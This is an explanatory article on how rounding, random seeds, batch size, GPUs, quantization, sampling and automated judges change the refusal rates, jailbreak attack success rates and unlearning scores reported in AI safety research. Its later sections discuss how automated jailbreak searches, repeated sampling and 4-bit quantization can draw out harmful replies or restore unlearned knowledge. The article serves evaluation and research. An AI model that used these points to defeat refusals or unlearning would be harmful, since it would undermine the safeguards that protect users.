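# How numerical precision, random seeds and hardware affect the results of AI safety training and unlearning

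## How rounding, seeds and hardware enter a safety result

Safety training teaches a large language model to decline harmful requests. Machine unlearning changes a model after training so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as a copyrighted novel or someone's contact details. Researchers judge both by test scores, and papers usually report one score per method, from one training run, at one numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each number in the model). Two methods' scores can differ because one method is better, but also because a computer rounded differently, training started from a different random seed, or the test ran on a different graphics processor (GPU).

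### What the scores measure

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines to fulfil. Developers want it to be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. Researchers call a high refusal rate on these harmless requests over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For both measures, a judge, usually another language model, has to label each reply.

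Unlearning tests use a forget set, the data to remove, and a retain set, the data on which the model should perform as well as before. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used four scores from the MUSE benchmark. The verbatim memorization score measures how closely the model's continuation of a forget-set passage matches the real text. The knowledge memorization score measures how well the model answers questions about the forget set. The privacy score measures how easily an outsider could tell forget-set text from text the model never saw, relative to a model retrained without the forget set. The utility score measures performance on the retain set. It is needed to interpret the forget-set scores, because a model that produced only gibberish would show almost no memorization.

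### Training: the seed and the arithmetic

Suppose a team trains a chat model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The team tests the model on 150 jailbreaks, counts 75 refusals and publishes a refusal rate of 50%.

The training seed is a number, set before training starts, that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model). A different seed would have produced a different model, and the published score would have been that model's score.

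Fixing the seed does not fully determine the model, because the arithmetic can also vary. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, three of which matter here. These formats are a binary form of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Gap between neighbours just above 256 |
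|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 |

BF16 covers the range of FP32 in half the space but rounds more coarsely. The next number it can represent after 256 is 258. The exact sum of 256 and 1 is 257, which is halfway between them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding 1 again has the same result, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258 because 1 + 1 makes 2 without rounding. FP16 and FP32 give 258 both ways, but the order of addition can still change their less significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum differs in the last bits with the order of the terms even in FP32.

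Real hardware usually loses less precision than the example suggests. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a page in the manual for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, multiplications of 16-bit matrices typically keep their running totals in FP32. But some GPUs round intermediate totals back to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this by default for BF16.

During training, the order of addition can change even when nothing else does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of the backward pass of FlashAttention, a common routine for part of the calculation that decides how to adjust the weights. The GPU's cores may add their contributions to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so two training runs with the same seed and the same data can diverge. Some versions of the routine avoid this but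 need about 40% more computation.

### Quantization: the model that users run

The team in the example may well have tested its model at full precision, that is, in a 16-bit or 32-bit format, while many users run a smaller copy. Quantization makes the copy by rounding the weights to a small set of values, often 16 (4 bits) or 256 (8 bits). The plainest method is round-to-nearest, which Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write as

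Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, and Δ, the step size, depends on the largest absolute weight in the group of weights that share it. Suppose a group contains the weights −0.80, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.03. At 4 bits the step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.1, and the weights become −0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. At 8 bits the step is 0.80 / 128 = 0.00625, and they become −0.8, 0.3375, 0.2625 and 0.03125. Rounding to 4 bits erases the difference between 0.34 and 0.26. It would also erase a small change to either weight, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain why unlearned knowledge can return after quantization. One unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group, so tools keep the groups small, often 32, 64 or 128 weights.

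Other quantizers depart from this recipe. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, round the weights column by column and adjust the remaining columns to change the layer's output on sample text as little as possible. AWQ scales up the weights that meet the largest inputs before rounding them, and scales the inputs down to match, which reduces the relative error where it would do the most harm. Lin and colleagues, who developed AWQ, also tried storing the most important weights at high precision, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the method. That worked, but Lin and colleagues rejected it because mixed formats run inefficiently on the hardware. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its "K-quants" divide blocks of 256 weights into sub-blocks with their own scales and sometimes their own minimums, according to *Which Quantization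 Should I Use?* (2026). The program also offers older formats with plain blocks of 32 weights, and "I-quants", which replace small groups of weights with entries from a codebook, according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026).

A build is one quantized version of a model, made by one tool with one setting. The term "4-bit" covers many builds, and two 4-bit builds of the same model contain different rounding errors.

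### Batch size and hardware

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, using very long sums. A server usually collects requests from several users into a batch and processes them together.

The number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU organises its sums. When the batch is large, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, and each core can compute its own from beginning to end. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, distributes them across cores and adds up the partial totals. It may also switch to a hardware instruction that suits small matrices and adds numbers in a different order. The result would be the same in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding depends on how the additions are grouped, as in 256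 + 1 + 1. The batch size depends on other users' traffic, so the last digits of the scores can change even when a user sends the same prompt.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, which makes parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines says this can affect some routines, but not the calculations that normally produce a reply. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. A later experiment supports them. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same token sequences twice alone and then in a batch. The two solo runs matched on every token, but the batched run sometimes differed. Software libraries set the order of addition based on the shape of the matrices, so calculations with a fixed shape repeat exactly.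 With one small Qwen model, sequences of 512 tokens gave the same results at every batch size tested, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the numbers and a batch of 32 did not. A laboratory that tested only at 512 tokens would therefore miss the problem.

The type and number of GPUs affect results in similar ways. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. On a mathematics test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The test has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. Using FP32 doubles memory use and running time.

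### One changed token

Many safety tests use greedy decoding (temperature zero), in which the program always takes the most probable next token. Small rounding differences don't change that choice at most positions, but they can when the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared solo and batched runs in FP16 at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 of them, and in every case the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. In BF16, which has three fewer mantissa bits, the rounding differences were exactly eight times as large, as expected (2^3 = 8), and the top token changed more often. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different greedy replies from the same model on the same hardware just by switching between BF16 and FP16. Whether the replies differed again depended mainly on the gap between the top two tokens.

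One changed token can change the rest of the reply, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The first 102 tokens were identical in every reply. At the next token, 992 replies placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the full replies included 80 different texts. When the company replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

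This matters little for a biography but more for a refusal, because the first few tokens tend to determine whether a model refuses. If "I" and "Sure" are almost equally likely at the start of a reply, rounding can change which one the model produces, and the judge then scores a different answer. Most prompts are far from such a tie, and changing the batch size alone rarely changes whether a model refuses.

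### Sampling

Chat products mostly sample each token at random according to its probability, so a model has a certain chance of refusing a given prompt, whereas greedy decoding would give one fixed answer. Fixing the random seed makes the sampled output repeatable only if the probabilities stay the same, and differences in rounding change them.

The prompts are also a sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from drawing a new reply to the same question, from data noise, which comes from having a limited number of questions. Data noise alone is large in safety work, where public datasets typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) calculates a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150 attempts. The imaginary team's 50% is therefore compatible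 with quite different true rates, even before anyone changes a seed or a GPU.

### The judge

The last step turns text into a label, and errors in this step can be larger than the effect being studied. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a hand review of 63 cases in which the automatic labels suggested that batch size had changed a model's behaviour. The behaviour had changed in only 17 of them. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer did not recognise as a refusal. Only one reviewer judged the cases, so the count of 17 is somewhat uncertain.

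Judges can also err consistently in one direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) had a language model judge replies that a small Qwen model had been forced to begin with compliant words. The judge labelled 21.1% of them harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Much of the gap came from replies cut off at the length limit. The judge tended to count these as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it, and neither reading is absurd.

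A constant undercount does limited damage to a comparison because it affects both sides, but an error that varies by model does more. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges over more than five million replies, and the difference between the two judges' attack success rates varied by model, reaching 24%. Style can cause such errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew a judge's preference between two answers by up to 98%, so a training method that only made a model more apologetic could appear to make it safer.

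### Scatter, systematic shift and churn

All these causes produce two kinds of error. Scatter changes direction from run to run, so it averages out over repeated runs. A systematic shift keeps the same direction, so extra runs measure it more precisely but don't remove it.

Whether a cause counts as scatter depends on what the experiment repeats. The effect of a lucky training seed is fixed in the model it produced, so testing that model a hundred times measures its refusal rate precisely but doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would behave. That is enough for a claim about this one model. For a claim about the training method, the seed is a source of scatter, and only more training runs will average it out. A quantized model's rounding errors are also the same on every run, but their effects can still scatter across prompts, pushing some replies towards refusal and others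 away from it.

Two measures distinguish the cases when two versions of a model answer the same prompts. The shift is the difference between their rates. Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs between the versions, in either direction. In the following example, an original model and two builds of it answer the same ten prompts. R means refusal and C means compliance.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Refusal rate |
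|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | C | C | 60% |
| Build A | R | R | R | R | C | C | R | R | C | C | 60% |
| Build B | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | 80% |

On the ten prompts, build A changes four labels, two in each direction, so churn is 40% and the shift is zero. Build B changes two, both towards refusal, so churn is 20% and the shift is +20 points. A looks more altered than B if you compare only individual replies, but unchanged if you compare only the rates. With so few prompts, B's shift could easily be due to chance.

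Kaya measured examples of both patterns in small chat models. When the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were supplied, 8-bit builds of three models changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. These changes were scatter, since the rate of harmful output moved by about one point or less in each model, too little to distinguish from zero. A 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B showed a shift on 400 jailbreak prompts with no forced opening. The original model complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points. Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, 54 went from compliance to non-compliance and 13 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a million tries.

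## The same refusal test with different batch sizes

In the first case, the weights, the prompts and greedy decoding stay the same, and only the way the server runs the model changes. The Feynman test that Thinking Machines published in September 2025 is an example. Its 1,000 replies included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

### Why a repeatable server gives different answers

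Thinking Machines attributes the differing replies to varying batch sizes rather than to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish. If so, a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would send the same replies, but each user controls only one of those requests. The company expects the same problem on CPUs and on TPUs (Google's AI chips).

Batch size doesn't explain every difference between runs. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompt several times to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Nvidia H100 GPU and got different texts, even with a batch size of one. The cause was the default routine for attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens. At the 280th token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single step in BF16 at that size, and the top two tokens swapped places. When the researchers switched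 that routine off, repeated runs matched to the last bit. A laboratory that runs its prompts one at a time can't assume that its results will repeat, but it can check a few prompts quickly.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

The GPU routines (kernels) that made all the Feynman replies identical are called batch-invariant because their order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines had to change normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a layer), matrix multiplication and attention, because only these three operations contain long sums.

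For matrix multiplication, the company used one fixed configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention was harder because, when a conversation is long, the GPU has to split the sum over earlier tokens among its cores, and the usual software chooses the number of pieces based on the load. A sum over 1,000 tokens might run as four pieces of 250 at one moment and as two pieces of 500 at another. The company fixed the size of the pieces instead, so this sum always runs as three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

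In the company's speed test, a one-GPU server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with standard kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel, 62% longer than with standard kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models.

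Busy servers can lose much more speed. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to 415 tokens per second. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, on machines with several GPUs. Each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal, though the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

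Faster methods now exist. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the software switches between them as the load changes. Xin and colleagues fix only the values that determine which kernel runs, and their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size groups and goes back whenever a token differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Qi and colleagues pad the prompts to keep the batch shape constant, which takes less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, but their guarantee holds only for one chosen batch size.

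Batch-invariant kernels are slower, but this matters little for a safety test with a few hundred prompts. The bigger drawback is that most services use standard kernels. A developer who tests only with batch-invariant kernels gets a repeatable score, but for a slightly different system from the one people use.

### Different texts, similar scores

Eighty different biographies of Feynman could all be equally accurate, so differences in wording don't show whether scores change. Yuan and colleagues measured scores by testing four models on mathematics and programming in their twelve set-ups. They used vLLM on Nvidia's A100 or L40S GPUs, with batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve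 set-ups, in percentage points, for the two mathematics tests.

| Model | 30 problems: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | 500 problems: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
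| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

FP32 removes nearly all the variation. FP16 usually gives steadier results than BF16. The reasoning models vary more because they may write up to 32,768 tokens, which gives rounding more chances to change a token, and because their top two tokens are often almost equally likely.

Batch size alone had no consistent effect on accuracy. In BF16, the Qwen reasoning model solved 14, 14 and 11 of the 30 problems with batches of 8, 16 and 32 on two A100s, and 13, 16 and 14 on four. In FP32 it solved 13 in all six set-ups. A researcher comparing two training methods on this test in BF16, using different batch sizes, could therefore see a gap of 10 percentage points or more that the methods did not cause.

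On larger tests, most of these changes cancel out, so there is churn, in the previous section's terms, but almost no shift. On the 500 problems in BF16, the two chat models gave differently worded answers to 78% and 90% of the questions across the twelve set-ups, yet the standard deviation of their accuracy stayed below one point. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models when they tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,319 school mathematics problems under light, heavy and extreme load. The Qwen model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The Llama model's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16, and its accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 94.9%.

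Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the GPU uses it, so all arithmetic runs in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it the Qwen reasoning model again solved 13 of the 30 problems in all six set-ups. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for researchers who test with a single greedy run. If the budget allows, they prefer several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars.

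### How often a refusal changes

Rounding has fewer chances to change a refusal than a mathematics answer, because a chat model's first few tokens often determine whether it refuses, while a mathematics answer comes at the end of a long derivation. Kadadekar measured refusals directly in four linked studies, published together in May 2026. The studies used greedy decoding and mostly models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in FP16.

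Study A covered 31,410 rows from three models, where a row is one prompt compared across serving conditions. The safety prompts were harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions that probe for social bias. Capability prompts, which asked about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, served as a control, because rounding can change any reply and a changed refusal is remarkable only if refusals change more often than other answers. The first results suggested that they do, with safety labels changing in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%. A repeat with prompts whose replies were more likely to change gave 1.68% and 0.42%, again a ratio of about four.

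This finding shrank for two reasons, one of which was the scoring. The hand review described in the previous section kept only 17 of 63 candidate changes. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16% overall. The denominator is unclear, because 17 out of 31,410 would be 0.05%, and 0.16% implies a base of about 10,600 rows. Either way, the rate is very low. The correction may also remove the gap between safety and capability. If only 27% of the safety changes were real, the safety rate falls from 0.51% to about 0.14%, which is the uncorrected rate for capability. This calculation is rough, but the scorer would plausibly do worse on refusals, because a model can decline a request in many ways, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter.

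The other reason was the choice of models. When study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, the ratio of safety changes to capability changes fell to 0.94, so the excess in study A was not a general property of chat models.

In study B, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of alignment training did not detectably predict this share in a sample of only 15 models. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't change if the text stays the same. A developer can still use it by comparing a model's replies at two batch sizes, which requires no judge, and examining refusals closely only if many replies differ. The 2.39% is probably too high, because study B used automatic pattern matching and no one reviewed the results by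 hand.

### Other people's requests, and a test of the cause

In study C, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied which requests shared the batch, and found no overall effect on safety labels. But the study could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about thirty times the corrected rate from study A. It could also confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. In the worst case, all the other requests ran alone, so an average effect of 4.7 points would require an effect of about 21 points among those that did share a batch. The result therefore makes a large effect unlikely but provides almost no evidence about a small one.

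In study D, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 rows whose labels had changed in study A on an H100, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant ones. With the standard kernels, 22 labels changed again, while with the batch-invariant kernels no labels or text changed. Batch-invariant kernels are designed to prevent such changes, but the result still shows that the 22 changes came from batch-dependent arithmetic and not from another feature of the server.

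Thirty-three of the changes did not recur, and only 15 of the 22 that did went in the same direction as before. A model can refuse a borderline prompt on one set-up and comply with it on another, so a list of "fragile prompts" from one machine is only a partial guide to which prompts are fragile on another.

### Do the changes make models less safe?

The direction of the changes differed between studies. In study A, after a correction to the scorer but before the hand review, 26 changes were towards unsafe behaviour and 18 towards safe behaviour, a split that could easily be due to chance. In study B, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching made the models slightly more cautious overall. In study C, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe behaviour.

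Kadadekar concludes that the direction depends on the set of models. Part of the difference could come from how often the models refused initially. If a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and rounding changes a few labels at random, about nine in ten of the changes will be from refusal to compliance. The 28 out of 31 in study C would fit such a model, but the counts alone can't distinguish random changes from a real tendency towards compliance.

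The two studies also varied different things, batch size in study B and the neighbouring requests in study C. They may have used different scorers too. The paper's discussion of limitations describes pattern matching for both studies, but according to its appendix, a language model judged the replies in study C.

Both counts are probably less certain than they look. The 31 changes in study C come from three conditions, so one fragile prompt could be counted up to three times. Study B tried batch sizes from 1 to 32, and some of these may effectively be the same test. In the experiments by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical rounding differences because the software handled all three the same way. If that was also true in study B, a prompt that changed at 16 would change at 32 too and be counted twice.

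### How far the 0.16% can be trusted

The corrected rate rests on one person's reading of 63 cases. Even if every judgement was right, the 95% interval for the share of real changes runs from about 18% to 39%, which would put the overall rate between 0.10% and 0.23%. The review could also only lower the rate, because it covered only rows where the automatic scorer had recorded a difference. It would not have caught a real change that the scorer missed, such as a reply that opened with an apology and then complied.

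Changing the batch size could alter refusals more often in BF16, which many services use, than in FP16, which Kadadekar used. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested one small Qwen model, a change of batch size altered the top token 45 times in FP16, 320 times in BF16 and never in FP32. If refusals followed the same pattern, they would change about seven times as often in BF16 as in FP16, or around 1% of the time. No one has shown that they do, and most token changes don't affect whether a model refuses.

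The evidence also leaves open whether very large models, or models spread across many GPUs, behave differently. In Xin and colleagues' mathematics tests, a 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers than a 30-billion-parameter one, so the problem may not simply grow with size. Reasoning models are more likely to behave differently, because they may write thousands of tokens before they refuse or comply. In that respect they are closer to the mathematics tests than to Kadadekar's short replies.

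### Compared with the differences that safety papers report

Many safety papers still take their main results from a single greedy run. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), which proposes a training method, does this for its main comparison, although it adds a check with five runs per model at a higher temperature. A change rate of 0.16% is negligible for such results. On average, it changes less than one label per run on a test with 500 prompts, and about one label every four runs on a test with 150. The small number of prompts causes far more error. With 150 prompts, the 95% interval calculated by Beyer and colleagues extends more than 8 points on either side of a 50% score.

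Even for the most fragile model in study B, a different batch size would rarely change the outcome of a comparison. At that model's rate of 2.39%, three or four labels in 150 would change. If twice as many changed in one direction as in the other, as happened across study B as a whole, the refusal rate would move by about 0.8 points. A shift of that size matters when two methods differ by a point, or when a paper reports that an attack never succeeded, but not when the methods differ by ten points.

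Other changes to how a model runs have much larger effects. In Kaya's test of a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, 67 of 400 labels changed, which is about a hundred times the corrected rate for batching. Kadadekar likewise advises developers to check quantization first and batch size second.

The choice of serving program can also affect results more than batch size does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six such programs on identical weights. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the highest and lowest attack success rates differed by 8.9 points, which is as large as many of the improvements reported in safety papers. Rounding explains only part of this difference. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the programs also have different default settings, which a careful researcher can correct. But changing only the attention routine within one program still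 altered the text of 39% to 55% of replies. As in study B, the effect on safety depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same attacks consistently in all six programs.

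## Refusal and attack scores that change between repeated runs

Chat services usually sample their replies, so a model with fixed weights may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. The judge that scores the replies can vary too, because it is often a language model that samples its verdict. The effect on a published score depends mainly on whether the score averages over many prompts or combines several attempts at each one.

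### How many labels change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often sampling picks a less probable token, and a value of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds.

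| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

Larsen also gives each request a stability index:

stability index = replies with the most common label / all replies

A request with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones has an index of 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received mixed labels across their 20 replies, but only 7% to 12% were unstable. In most of the mixed cases, at least 16 of the 20 replies had the same label.

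The percentages in the table are higher than churn because churn compares only two runs. If one of a request's five labels differs from the rest, the request counts as mixed, but two of its runs picked at random differ only 40% of the time. Based on Larsen's average indices, two runs would disagree on about 4% of requests at temperature 0 and about 10% at temperature 1.0.

Larsen concludes that a single test misclassifies 7.6% of requests (7.5% in the results section). This figure covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with the four temperatures pooled and a larger Llama model as the judge. The error was 1.3% at temperature zero and 9.7% at temperature 1.0. The "correct" label is the most common one, so the error rate equals one minus the average stability index. If a model complies in 8 of 20 replies, the correct label is refusal and each compliant reply counts as an error, even though the model really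 does comply some of the time.

Stability also varied by the type of request. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test with many copyright requests will therefore look much less repeatable than one without them.

Newer and larger models also change their answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) retested harmless prompts that models had refused once, sending each prompt four more times. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 10.1% of them at least once, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol 1.9%. These figures are rough because they depend on how the researchers count replies on which two judges disagree. For GPT-5.6 sol, reasonable counting rules gave results from 1.1% to 29.1%.

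### Why labels change at temperature zero

Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so Larsen's seeds had no effect at temperature 0 and the five runs repeated the same setup. Even so, 7.8% of requests received mixed labels across them, about fifty times the 0.16% that Kadadekar estimated for changes in batch size.

Rounding explains part of the variation between runs. Larsen's server processed requests in batches of 32, with no settings to make the results repeatable. Llama gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%.

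Another part of the variation comes from the judge, because it ran at a temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for 9 of them. At least 9 of this model's 81 mixed results therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on requests with varying replies, it would account for about 51 of the 81, but those requests may be easier or harder to judge. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical replies.

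The two studies also counted differently. Larsen compared five runs, used three labels and, unlike Kadadekar, did not review the changes by hand. Across all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of requests got mixed results with three labels. With two labels, the average fell to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals. The 7.8% is therefore how often the model and judge together produce mixed labels over five runs. The chance that a model refuses a request once and fully complies the next time is lower, but Larsen's data don't show by how much.

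Replies from commercial services also vary at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models. Haiku 4.5's replies were identical 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5% of the time.

### When every repetition must succeed

Monteuuis and colleagues mainly tested automated attacks, whose results can vary by chance at two stages. First, a program generates an attack by trying many prompts and keeping one that a judge model marks as successful. Researchers then evaluate that prompt, and the judge may mark it as unsuccessful. The team varied the two stages separately for four attack methods and five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

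In the evaluation stage, a prompt counted as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. One method dropped from 96% to 80%. The rates didn't fall when the judge ran at temperature 0, so the drop came from the judge's own sampling and not from changes in the model's replies. The effect was much larger with the judge at temperature 1.0, where one method's success rate over ten verdicts was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0.

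During generation, a search that stops at the first harmful verdict keeps some prompts that succeeded only by chance. When the search required ten harmful verdicts in a row, the success rate over ten later verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in describing rates based on one verdict as inflated. Suppose a judge labels a borderline reply harmful 90% of the time. A single verdict would count the reply as a success in 90% of tests, which fairly reflects the judge's verdicts on average. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would count it as a success only 35% of the time (0.9^10). This stricter rule measures consistency, so it gives a lower rate whenever verdicts vary. The attack methods ranked the same under both rules.

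The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper mentions a test set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, a single changed result moves the rate for one seed by 10 percentage points.

### When one success is enough

Many attack studies use the opposite rule and count a request as a success if any attempt works. The choice of rule can affect the score more than the choice of attack, as the following table shows for independent attempts with a fixed chance of success.

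| Chance per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attack methods, A and B. They tested both on 50 requests to the Vicuna-7B model. A succeeded on 64% of the requests and B on 32%, but A could collect up to 25 replies per request through five separate searches, while B got only one reply. When the team allowed both methods up to five replies and limited A to a single search, A's rate fell to 16% and B's rose to 66%. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because A also lost four of its five starting points. The team ran each version once and doesn't claim statistical significance, but chance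 alone would rarely move a rate on 50 requests from 64% to 16%.

Repeated sampling can also produce successes without any attack. When the same team sent the 50 requests unchanged to Llama 2-7B, none succeeded on a single attempt. When the team sampled 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, a Qwen3 judge found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the share at about 42%. If every request were equally difficult, a 0.7% chance of success per reply would be enough to reach 50%.

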